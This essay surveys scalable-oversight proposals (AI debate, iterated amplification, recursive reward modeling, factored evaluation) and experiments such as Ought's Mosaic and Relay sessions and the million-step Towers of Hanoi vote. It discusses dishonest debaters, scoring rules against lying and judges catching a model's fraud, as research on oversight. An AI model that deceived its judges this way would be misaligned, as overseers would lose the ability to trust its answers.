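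In the original version of debate, one judge reads the whole debate, while in Ought's design a new judge sees only one subquestion and the two replies. Both are forms of factored evaluation, since no judge sees more than a small part of the reasoning behind an answer, but only Ought's design divides the judging itself. A judge who reads the whole debate can notice when a debater contradicts an earlier statement, and can interpret each remark in context. But the debate can't be longer than one person can follow, and a persuasive opening may influence how the judge reads the rest.

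Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements whose judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In principle this can be enough, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go between masters by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. But Irving and colleagues suspect that people may do worse when judging this way, because it feels less natural. Ought's design requires judges to work with a similarly limited view.

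When judges see so little, the rules have to prevent the experts from changing their story. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long. Alice claims that its first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. If Bob justifies the lemma from earlier results, Alice can't then reject those results, because she has already said that everything before the lemma is correct. A judge can then check one inference without having read the proof. The judge may not even know what all the terms mean, although Irving and colleagues admit that people may not be good at checking statements with words they don't understand.

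A single line of argument works less well when the answer depends on many weak pieces of evidence. One debater can summarize the combined evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether this works when the pieces don't combine as simply as receipts, which can just be added up.

### Proposals, objections and quantifiers

Irving and colleagues compare these ways of training to formulas in logic, and Leike and colleagues extend the comparison to their own scheme. In the formulas, the quantifier ∃*x* means "there is an *x* such that", and the quantifier ∀*y* means "for every *y*". *H*(*q*, …) stands for a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question *q* and whatever else is in the parentheses.

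If the judge can answer the question directly, the formula is simply *H*(*q*). If the judge can't find an answer but can recognize one, it is

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

where *x* is a solution that the model proposes. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With known methods, finding such a trip can take exponentially long, but anyone can quickly check a trip that somebody else found. Ordinary reward modeling is for tasks like this, in which the agent proposes something and the user evaluates it.

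Some proposals look good until somebody raises the right objection. To accept one safely, the judge needs to know that it would survive them all:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).

In the vacation debate, *x* is Alice's destination and *y* is anything Bob could say against it. The judge can't check every *y*, but doesn't have to if Bob is good at finding the most damaging objection. If Alice's choice survives that one, it probably survives the rest. An objection can itself have a flaw, such as ignoring the expedited passport service, so a reply adds another ∃ and a reply to the reply adds another ∀. In theory, a debate of this kind whose length grows moderately with the size of the question can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This assumes perfect players and a judge who never makes a mistake in the final check.

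In the version by Leike and colleagues, agent A<sub>2</sub> proposes *x*, agent A<sub>1</sub> provides assistance *y*, and the user evaluates the proposal with the help of *y*. Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier. The formula describes recursive reward modeling well only if the helpers act as critics. If A<sub>1</sub> looks for the worst flaw in a novel, the user has some reason to think that no flaw is worse. If A<sub>1</sub> writes a plot summary, it is not looking for objections, so a favorable impression of one summary is little evidence about "every *y*". Leike and colleagues allow for helpers that act as critics, noting that the agents could be copies of one model that play against each other.

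### Whether debate needs factored cognition

In the proof example, debate works because the opponents can reduce a large dispute to a step that the judge can check. Abram Demski argues in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that debate might be useful even for questions that don't divide so neatly. Rohin Shah challenged him in a long exchange under the post, and each gave up one of his claims.

Shah distinguishes two versions of the assumption that questions can be divided. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or find subquestions whose answers lead to the right result. In the weak version, a suitable tree of subquestions exists, and a person could check each step of it but might not be able to find it. Amplification needs the strong version because a human divides the questions. Debate needs only the weak version if the debaters are capable enough to find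 the tree.

Shah's argument for this resembles the search through the receipts. The opponent has to dispute one of the subanswers that support the honest debater's answer, which moves the debate one level down the tree. If the tree is finite, the debate eventually reaches a leaf, where the judge can see that the honest debater is right.

Demski replied that an opponent may refuse to dispute any particular subanswer. Suppose the honest debater says that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks the sum into steps. The opponent says that it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which of the honest debater's steps is wrong, the opponent says that there must be an error but that finding it might take a long time. If the debate then follows the opponent's argument, and the opponent supports every false sum with another false sum, it may never reach a contradiction. Shah suggested that the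 debate could explore both arguments in parallel, with twice as much work. The honest debater's advantage depends on rules about what a debater has to answer, and the original game leaves most of these rules to the judge.

Demski's own case for debate assumes a judge who is easily misled, whereas the judge in the logical formulas is reliable but has limited time. He imagines somebody who uses an AI system to plan a salesman's route and approves any route the system describes as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length. This person could do the check and would see the mistake if somebody explained it. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater and assumes that every bad argument has one. A misleading defeater is also a bad argument, so it has a defeater of its own. Debate would then protect the judge from manipulation, even if nobody could arrange the reasons for the right answer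 in a tree.

To encourage honest defeaters, Demski proposes a scoring rule. After each statement, the judge decides whether it would defeat the previous one if nobody replied. If so, the speaker gains one point and the opponent loses two. A debater who lies convincingly and is then refuted loses one point overall. If the penalty were only one point, the liar would break even, and would gain a point whenever the debate stopped before the refutation. With a two-point penalty, a lie loses points on average if the opponent refutes it more than half the time, so conceding is better.

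Shah pointed out that this fails if honest arguments also have convincing replies. The first debater could lie, and the second would concede, expecting the liar to "refute" even a good objection. If every statement has a convincing reply, no score based on the judge's reactions can separate honesty from dishonesty. Shah argued that if some honest arguments have no convincing reply, the ordinary rule that one side wins and the other loses already gives debaters a reason to be honest. Demski conceded that his scoring rule helps, at best, under odd assumptions that would leave debate in serious trouble anyway. He still thought that honest replies might be easier to find than dishonest ones, which could favor honesty during training.

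Shah had also claimed that Demski's assumptions reintroduced factored cognition, since a series of defeaters forms a tree that a judge can check. Demski countered with the question of what Plato ate two days before he met Socrates. If the true answer is fish but no evidence of it survives, the correct answer has no supporting tree, however many bad arguments have defeaters. Shah accepted that Demski's assumptions do not imply even the weak version of factored cognition.

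Debate may therefore be possible without factored cognition, but it would do less. It would help a judge who could assess an answer if nobody were misleading them. Demski expects his argument to cover roughly the tasks in which a judge can check a proposed solution, and is unsure about harder ones. If the answer is a ten-thousand-page report, a judge protected from manipulation would still have to assess all of it. For such cases, Demski suggests letting the judge start smaller debates about parts of the question, which would bring back factored evaluation.

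### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What is divided | Who divides it | Who supplies the candidate answer | What trains the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification with imitation | Producing an answer | A human, or a model that imitates the human | The human, by combining the replies of copies of the model | Predicting the combined answer |
| Iterated amplification with rewards | Judging an answer | A human, or a model that imitates the human | The model in training | A rating from the human and copies of the model |
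| Recursive reward modeling | Judging an outcome, one aspect at a time | The user, possibly with help from other agents | The newest agent | A reward model that predicts the user's assisted feedback |
| Debate with one judge | The dispute between two answers | The debaters | The debaters | Winning or losing the debate |
| Ought's design with many judges | The dispute and the judging | Judges, who ask subquestions | Two experts | The judge's choice, if a model takes the experts' place |

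In 2025 and 2026, developers commonly train language models with a reward model that predicts human preferences. This is the basis of recursive reward modeling, without the recursion, and the only part of these methods in everyday use. How much earlier models help the human raters is harder to establish, because developers publish few details about how they train their newest systems. Debate is still mainly a subject of research. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, which FAR.AI published, presents debates between AI systems with a human moderator as its main research agenda. The aim is for a human to have fully understood why an answer is correct whenever people rely on it. Researchers also still study imitation, but Cohen and Hutter's 2025 paper concerns systems that imitate humans, whereas amplification needs a model to imitate a human who can consult many copies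 of that model.

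## Experiments that divided the production of answers

Iterated amplification depends on someone being able to split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers correctly. Ought tested this with human participants in 2018, and researchers have since tried it with language models on arithmetic, trivia, novels and a puzzle that takes a million moves. In some experiments the workers had to decide how to split the task, and in others the experimenters told them how. Success in the second kind shows that workers can carry out small steps reliably, but not that anyone could have found those steps for an unsolved question.

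### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

Ought's program Mosaic gives each question in a tree its own page, or workspace, where a participant can answer it or write subquestions for others. Ought first expected a human manager to assign the workspaces, but this proved unexpectedly hard, so a developer added an automatic scheduler. The scheduler stops two people from working on the same workspace, spreads the work evenly across the root questions, and holds each question back until its subquestions have answers.

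Over two months in late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions online. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies AI safety) and similar organizations. Together they put in about 50 hours, including time spent discussing strategy. In six sessions they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and they generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

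The 90-second limit was there to force people to divide the work, since someone with ten minutes could simply read the passage and answer the question. Each workspace had a time budget, and a participant could use it or pass some of it on to a subquestion. But the limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to think that this might make the problem harder than it needed to be. A participant who misreads a sentence in a hurry has made a mistake that has little to do with whether the question can be divided.

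Ought therefore became more optimistic about limiting the text that goes in and out of each workspace, for example to 400 characters (roughly 70 words). Participants can then think for as long as they like, but they can't read the whole passage. This comes closer to testing the main idea of factored cognition, but it no longer tests whether short bursts of thinking are enough.

The sessions also showed how much extra work the division creates. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with Mosaic, or 6 to 24 times as long. If those hours are elapsed time and several people worked at once, the total labor was even greater. Because each session lasted only an hour, participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

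To save time, Ought added oracles, participants with full background information and no limit on their budget. Suppose a question about an author's attitude leads to the subquestion of whether the second paragraph mentions a storm. People could easily answer this by dividing up the paragraph, so the experimenters would learn very little from watching them do it. An oracle answers it at once, and the participants with limited context spend their time on subquestions that might resist division. But somebody has to guess which subquestions are easy to divide. If the guess is wrong, a tree that reaches the right answer with an oracle's help might have failed without it. Even with oracles, the size of the trees was one of Ought's reasons for turning to evaluation in 2019.

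Participants also needed to agree on how to work together, such as whether someone who can't make good use of the remaining time should spend it anyway or hand it back. They collected proposed norms in a shared document but did not yet follow them consistently.

Ought hesitated to draw conclusions from these sessions, but tentatively judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. However, they had needed practice on this kind of question to get as far as they did, and Ought suspected that the experiments had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

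Ought called the sessions exploratory because it mainly wanted to learn how to run such experiments. Even complete success would not have shown that a group can answer questions its members can't answer alone, since one person can answer an SAT question in ten minutes.

### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

Mosaic makes participants arrange their work as a tree. Ought built a second program, Relay, to see what people would do without that requirement. Relay used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require writing some code. An easy one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player gets the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player takes over the notes and the code. The relay ends when somebody computes the correct answer, which the website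 can confirm.

By the end of 2018, 98 people had signed up and had spent about 47 hours in total on 281 attempts at 40 problems, solving four. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) gives slightly higher totals of 103 players and 48 hours, with the same four solutions.

The low success rate, four out of 40, may partly reflect how little time the players spent on each problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. The 281 attempts gave each problem an average of 70 minutes of work, but 15 of the problems had fewer than five attempts, or less than 50 minutes. Many problems therefore got no more time than a single programmer might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that the relay is probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players, but they did not compare the two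 rigorously.

How individual problems went is more informative than the total. In three attempts at a problem named Prize Strings, players quickly built on what others had done and got the right answer. One participant recalled a problem about prime numbers where the notes made it clear that the next step was a fast test of whether a number is prime, which was feasible in ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. At other times the same participant opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the entire turn reading. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes for the next player.

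The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for up to seven hours in total on a problem named Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but a bug in one line of the code remained when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and a complicated program in ten minutes. Writing a test for prime numbers makes a good self-contained task because somebody can describe exactly what the code should do. Finding an error is much harder to describe as a task when nobody knows where the error is, or even that it exists.

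Relay limited players' time but let them read everything, including the original problem, so it tested whether notes can pass on an understanding of the problem, not whether people can contribute without one. Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment was not particularly informative about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could each explain why the groups struggled.

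### Splits that the experimenters supplied

In both experiments, participants had to work out how to divide the task. When a person already knows a complete procedure, a program can sometimes learn it from very few examples. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, showed this with Affable, a program that records how a person answers a question and repeats the steps when they apply again. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal notation that can express any computation. After he had worked through two short expressions, the program could evaluate all others by itself, including some that run forever. But Elkins started from a known method, and nobody has a similar method for deciding what an author thinks or which policy would work best.

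Christiano and colleagues also used known methods in their tests of iterated amplification. In one of their five tasks, the model X was given a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to a position, and had to compute where an item would be after up to 63 applications of the rule. A hand-written program, H, split the applications in half. To find an item's position after 40 applications, H queried X for its position after 20, then for where an item starting from that position would be after another 20. In other tasks, X had to find the distance between two points in a network or the value of a variable from a chain of definitions.

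X learned all five tasks. H had to demonstrate the split between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, whereas a model that learned directly from correct answers needed tens of millions of them. The figure for H excludes the very large number of answers X also trained on, which copies of X and H's imitator, H′, produced automatically. Amplification needed somewhat more training steps than direct learning and about twice as much computation per question, but it required less work from the expert, which matters most if the expert is a person.

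H and its copies of X answered questions at each depth slightly less accurately than X answered questions one level simpler, because they needed several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer. In these tasks the drop in accuracy was small enough for training to succeed.

The tests show that the training method works if a suitable split exists and somebody can demonstrate it. Christiano and colleagues state that the tests give no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy splits such tasks would need. They expect realistic tasks to take far more demonstrations.

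### Models that write the subquestions

In 2019, Ought tried to get a language model to divide questions into subquestions. It trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for use with Complex Web Questions, a collection of questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" The system wrote the subquestions, looked up each one on Google, and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

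Ought also trained GPT-2 on estimation questions, such as how many cells there are in an adult frog of a certain species. A person might split this into two questions, the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, and divide the first answer by the second. The model's steps matched those of a human 15% of the time on questions it had not seen. Some of its other steps may also have been reasonable, since there is often more than one way to make an estimate. Here the model did have to find a split for each new question, although it learned from human demonstrations in a rigid format. Ought called the results weak initial evidence that training language models to divide questions might be promising.

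The research group EleutherAI later tested GPT-3, a larger successor, on two kinds of arithmetic. The first was nested expressions like ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), which have to be worked out from the innermost parentheses outward. The prompt contained ten examples, showing either every intermediate step or only the final answer. The second kind used functions defined in terms of other functions. Each value required two more, so the number of calculations grew exponentially with depth. GPT-3 listed the values it needed in one step and combined them in another.

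| Depth | Nested, with steps | Nested, answer only | Branching, divided | Branching, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Dividing the work helped in every row, but accuracy still fell sharply as the problems got deeper. In the nested expressions, the share of incorrect steps rose from 34% at depth 1 to 80% at depth 3. Each step was harder in the deeper problems because the model had to copy out a longer expression. The sample prompt for the branching task also contains wrong values, which may account for some of the errors. For example, it gives *f*(5) as 5, then calculates with 44.

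EleutherAI's third test did not give GPT-3 a ready-made procedure, whereas the examples in the arithmetic tests had shown it exactly how to proceed. The third test used MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 got about 22% right whether or not the prompt contained worked solutions, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspects that the problems were hard because the solutions left out the conceptual leaps that lead from the text to the right calculation. Later models are far better at mathematics, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests show unusually clearly the difference between following a known way to split a problem and finding one.

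### Summaries of whole books

Some tasks can be divided without any insight. To summarize a novel, one can cut it into sections, summarize each, join the summaries, and repeat the process on the result until one short text is left. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A fixed algorithm cut the text by length, so the model never had to decide how to divide a book. Three levels of summaries were enough for books with hundreds of thousands of words.

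People trained the model by writing summaries and by comparing pairs of its summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model was given, either a section of the book or a set of earlier summaries. This made feedback affordable, since collecting it from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Both the production of the final summary and the feedback were divided, but nobody combined the judgments into a verdict on the whole summary during training.

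For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other reader's summary and the models' summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

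Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate on the way up the tree. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model was given only part of it and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". At the next level, the model is given this summary instead of the novel, so neither it nor a person judging its work at that level has the information needed to catch the error.

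To reduce such mistakes, Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier sections as context. This can't help if a detail only becomes important later, as in a mystery novel. Other information is lost because it is spread too thinly. If two characters slowly come to resent each other, each sign of it may be too minor for a chapter summary, and the final summary will then miss one of the book's main themes even though every chapter summary was reasonable. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns how to divide the text might avoid some of these problems, but they doubt it would avoid them all.

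Training on the upper levels of the tree did not fix the errors either. A model trained only on the first group of sections (typically 10 to 13) and the summary combining them did about as well as one trained on whole trees. Wu and colleagues also used single sections to compare training on demonstrations with training on comparisons between summaries. People could compare two summaries three times as fast as they could write one. Once the model had trained on 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, further comparisons improved it much more efficiently than further demonstrations.

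### A million moves without an error

A worker who makes one mistake in a thousand steps will almost certainly fail at a million-step task in which every step has to be right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show that a language model can complete such a task if several calls to the model vote on each step.

Their task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for the 20 disks in the experiment. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the entire solution usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed almost completely with more.

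Meyerson and colleagues use a separate call to the model for each move. The call gets the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p*, and suppose that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for the vote. Then the correct answer wins with probability

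*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

If a single call is wrong once in a thousand times, a million-step solution without voting will contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the expected number to about one. With a lead of three, the wrong answer wins only about once in a billion steps, so all million steps will very probably be correct. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with a small, inexpensive model, GPT-4.1 mini, and it solved the puzzle without an error.

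Voting works best on very small pieces, because the votes have to match exactly. If each call made 10,000 moves instead of one, two calls would rarely agree on all of them. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole solution would cost more than ten thousand times as much as it does with one move per call, at the same error rate. With one move per call, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

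The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was only nearly true. One move needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such shared errors by throwing out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, taking both as signs of confusion. Unusually long answers were wrong about 10% of the time.

The puzzle also makes the work easy to hand over. The next worker needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move, no matter how many moves came before. Relay's players had to pass on a half-finished program and the reasons for it, and their notes grew until some players had no time left to act on what they read.

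Meyerson and colleagues gave the model both the steps and the strategy. The instructions were to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. They did this to separate what they call execution from insight, the ability to come up with a plan. GPT-4.1 mini could probably have come up with the plan itself, since models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody gives them one, but only because the puzzle is famous. They acknowledge that a short computer program could also solve it. Their experiment shows that a very long chain of small steps can be reliable, which people had good reason to doubt. It does not show how many important problems reduce to such a chain, which they call the central question for their method.

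The smallest possible pieces may not always be best. *LEAD* (2026) also finds that language models need to divide long tasks to carry them out reliably without external tools, but it looks for a "Goldilocks zone" where the pieces are neither too large nor too small.

### Letting the model choose the split

Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test in which the model had to work out how to split the problem. Given a multiplication problem, one call proposes two simpler problems and a way to combine their answers. Other calls vote on several proposals, and the process repeats for each simpler problem, down to a fixed depth of five. Calls also vote on the answers and the combined results. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without a mistake and reached its target of 95% for six-digit numbers.

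In this version the model had to choose the intermediate problems itself. Still, schools teach a way to break up multiplication, and GPT-4.1 mini's training data surely included many explanations of it. The system also relies on evaluation at every stage, because it chooses each split using calls that judge the proposals. Meyerson and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests splits chosen by a model, using more varied tasks. A supervising model divides each task into sub-goals and records which ones depend on others. The system then handles each sub-goal in a separate context, so it can correct an error in one without disturbing the rest. The tests covered planning trips, science tasks in a simulated world, and questions that require facts from several articles. The system did better than other planning methods while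 using up to 82% less text. This is good evidence that current models can find useful splits for ordinary tasks. It is weaker evidence about questions too hard for any single worker, because a capable person could do most of these tasks alone.

Systems built for practical use also tend to give workers more context than Ought did. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns a long everyday request into an ordered list of subtasks and combines their results at the end. Each later subtask receives the accumulated state of the whole job, though not a full record of every action. The work is divided to avoid overloading the model, so the system has no reason to keep workers from seeing the whole request. If such a system succeeds, it may be because the model understands the whole request, which factored cognition is supposed to make unnecessary.

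Letting the model choose how to divide a task isn't always worthwhile. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Agentless, a system that repairs software by following a fixed sequence of steps, as evidence that simpler control can be preferable. A developer who knows how a kind of task divides can write the split down once, so the model can't choose a bad one.

If a model divides a task badly, the error can affect every later step. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) treats faulty splits as a separate class of failure, in which an agent understands the goal but divides it into steps that are incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong order. Each step may look sensible by itself. Voting on individual steps, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, would not help, because every voter could correctly carry out a step that should not be in the plan.

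So somebody has to check the plan too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of methods for long tasks, gives the example of SayCan, a system in which a language model proposes steps for a robot and a second component estimates whether the robot can carry them out. The second component can base its estimate on the robot's past attempts at picking things up. To check a split of an open question, such as which climate policies would work, someone would have to judge whether the answers to the subquestions would settle it, before anyone has answered them.

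## Why evaluation was expected to be easier to divide

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for the group's switch, in March of that year, from dividing the production of answers to dividing their evaluation:

1. If experts or models can already give good answers, people should use those answers instead of rebuilding them from small pieces.
2. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one.
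3. Producing an answer of any interesting complexity takes an extremely large tree, and the obvious ways of cutting the tree down lead almost to factored evaluation anyway.
4. Evaluation tells a model in training which behavior is better, whereas a demonstration shows only the intended behavior.

Ought called evaluation the better research direction for the time being and expected deployed systems to combine it with generation. The supply of ready answers and the need for rewards would favor evaluation even if it were no easier to divide than generation. Only the claims about easy checking and large trees concern how well the work divides.

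### Using answers that already exist

Ought particularly wanted to use models trained end-to-end, which learn to answer questions without anyone specifying the steps. Few such models could answer hard questions in 2019, but many can as of 2026, often without needing anyone to divide the question.

In *claude cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth describes a problem about a network of *m*<sup>3</sup> points with three links leading out of each. The task is to divide the links into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every *m* from 4 to 16, and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to solve the general case. Stappers coached Claude on recording its progress, but Claude itself reformulated the problem and chose the plan of attack, which Knuth calls "quite admirable". There was no need to build a tree of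 workers to do the same thing. Some tasks still need one, such as Meyerson and colleagues' million-move puzzle.

But Ought wanted to use end-to-end models only as long as people could evaluate their outputs, and progress on evaluation has been slower. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that coding agents now produce complex candidate solutions easily, and that verifying them reliably has become the harder problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that the training of research and coding agents is often limited by the verification of their behavior, not by their raw capability. Better models have therefore made evaluation more important, as Ought expected, but its importance doesn't make it easier to divide.

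Taking answers from end-to-end models also makes it harder to see how they were produced. A tree of workers leaves a written question and answer at every node, which anyone can go back and read. A neural network's answer has no such record, and an explanation that the model writes afterwards may not describe how it got there. Ought later partly retreated from its 2019 argument. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* explains why Ought was devoted to "process-based systems", in which people supervise the steps as well as the result.

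### Three meanings of "easier"

"Checking is easier than doing" can mean that checking takes less work, that it splits into smaller independent pieces, or that it still gives the right verdict when some of the pieces are wrong. Ought's example was Sudoku, where all three are true to some extent.

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. A solver may have to try many possibilities, but a checker only has to compare the grid with the printed clues and look for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Twenty-seven workers could split the search for repeats, each seeing only nine digits. If exactly one digit in the finished grid is wrong, it repeats another digit in its row, its column and its box, so three workers have a chance to notice.

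Other work is quick to check, but the checking is hard to divide. Suppose two lawyers spend three months drafting a contract of 1,000 clauses. A third lawyer can read it in two days and notice that clause 12 requires delivery in March, while clause 840 forbids delivery before June. If each worker may see only two clauses, they have to compare 499,500 pairs, because any two clauses might conflict. At one minute per pair, that takes 8,325 hours, several times as long as the drafting, and the workers would still miss a conflict that appears only when three clauses are read together. Sorting the clauses by subject first would avoid most of these comparisons, but whoever sorts them has to foresee which subjects can conflict.

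Checking can also be easy to divide even when it takes a lot of work. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. But each statement can go to a different worker. Wei also mentions adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work to check as to do. If whoever does the sum writes down every carried digit, 900 workers can each check one column.

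Factored evaluation requires checking that can be divided, and a check that takes little work may not be divisible. It also depends on how workers' mistakes affect the result. Suppose each of the 27 Sudoku workers overlooks a repeated digit 10% of the time, independently of the others. The three workers who could notice a single wrong digit will then all miss it only once in a thousand times. But if each worker also reports a repetition that isn't there 10% of the time, and one objection is enough to reject the grid, a correct grid passes only about 6% of the time.

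To fix this, each worker who objects can name the two cells they think contain the same digit, and a second worker can check those cells. If the second worker wrongly confirms 10% of mistaken objections, a correct grid passes about 76% of the time. Sudoku tolerates errors by individual workers because each mistake in the grid shows up in several places and an objection is easy to confirm. The receipts example has only the second advantage, because only the worker who reads the sixth receipt can tell that it is for $83 and not $92.

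### Evidence that checking costs less

In recursive reward modeling, Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behavior, whether measured in labor, effort or the number of insights required. They support this partly with complexity theory. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Their problem of finding a round trip through a network is in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

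Leike and colleagues make an exception for outcomes that can take only a few forms, such as "yes" or "no", which may be no easier to evaluate than to produce. To judge whether "yes" is right, the judge has to answer the question. They expect evaluation to become easier than production again once the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. In factored evaluation, the experts' answers to subquestions provide this explanation, so the method needs experts who can give reasons as well as correct answers.

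Jan Leike, that paper's first author, defended the assumption again in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), this time mostly with everyday examples. Buyers can compare smartphones much more easily than they could build one. Spectators can tell who is winning a game even if they could never play as well as the players. Employers judge employees' work in a fraction of the time it takes to do it. He also noted that evaluation is hard in the market for nutritional supplements, where buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out what a product contains, and many products are of low quality.

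His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviewers at three hours each). When the conference had separate committees assess the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept 77% of them. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, so this is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because both committees can overlook the same error. Leike limits his claim to writing a paper that gets into the conference.

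Even if accepted, these examples support only the claim that checking something takes less effort than making it. Each reviewer read a whole paper, and a buyer comparing smartphones can judge each phone as a whole. None of the examples involves a judge who sees only a small part and has to rely on others for the rest.

Leike wrote that factored cognition relies much less than recursive reward modeling does on evaluation being easier than generation. He used "factored cognition" in its older sense of dividing the production of answers, so his remark doesn't apply to factored evaluation.

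Wei adds that people can often make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition math problem, and with a good set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, so this saves work mainly when many answers to the same question need checking.

### Problems whose solutions are hard to check

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the argument from complexity theory. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ concerns only those problems and does not show how common they are. Wentworth gives an example where checking is harder than generating. Anyone can write a program that eventually halts, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

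A commenter replied that the customer doesn't have to accept every possible program. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high and receives one that is barely higher can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Another commenter suggested that the supplier deliver a proof with each program, so that the customer can reject any program whose proof is too hard to check.

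Factored evaluation follows the same policy when it requires experts to support their answers with subanswers that a judge can follow. The drawback is that the judge also has to reject correct answers that nobody can support in this way. Leike accepts this drawback. If a model's code relies on an intuition for which the model can provide no evidence, he would throw the code out even if the intuition is right, and perhaps use much less efficient code instead.

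Wentworth was mainly concerned with properties that have to hold in every case. He argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, because the verifier has to rule out every possible attack. He also thought that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The commenter who had brought up the sand answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Such a chance may be enough for a model in training, which produces thousands of answers and loses reward whenever a judge catches it, but it is less reassuring when a great deal depends on a single piece of software.

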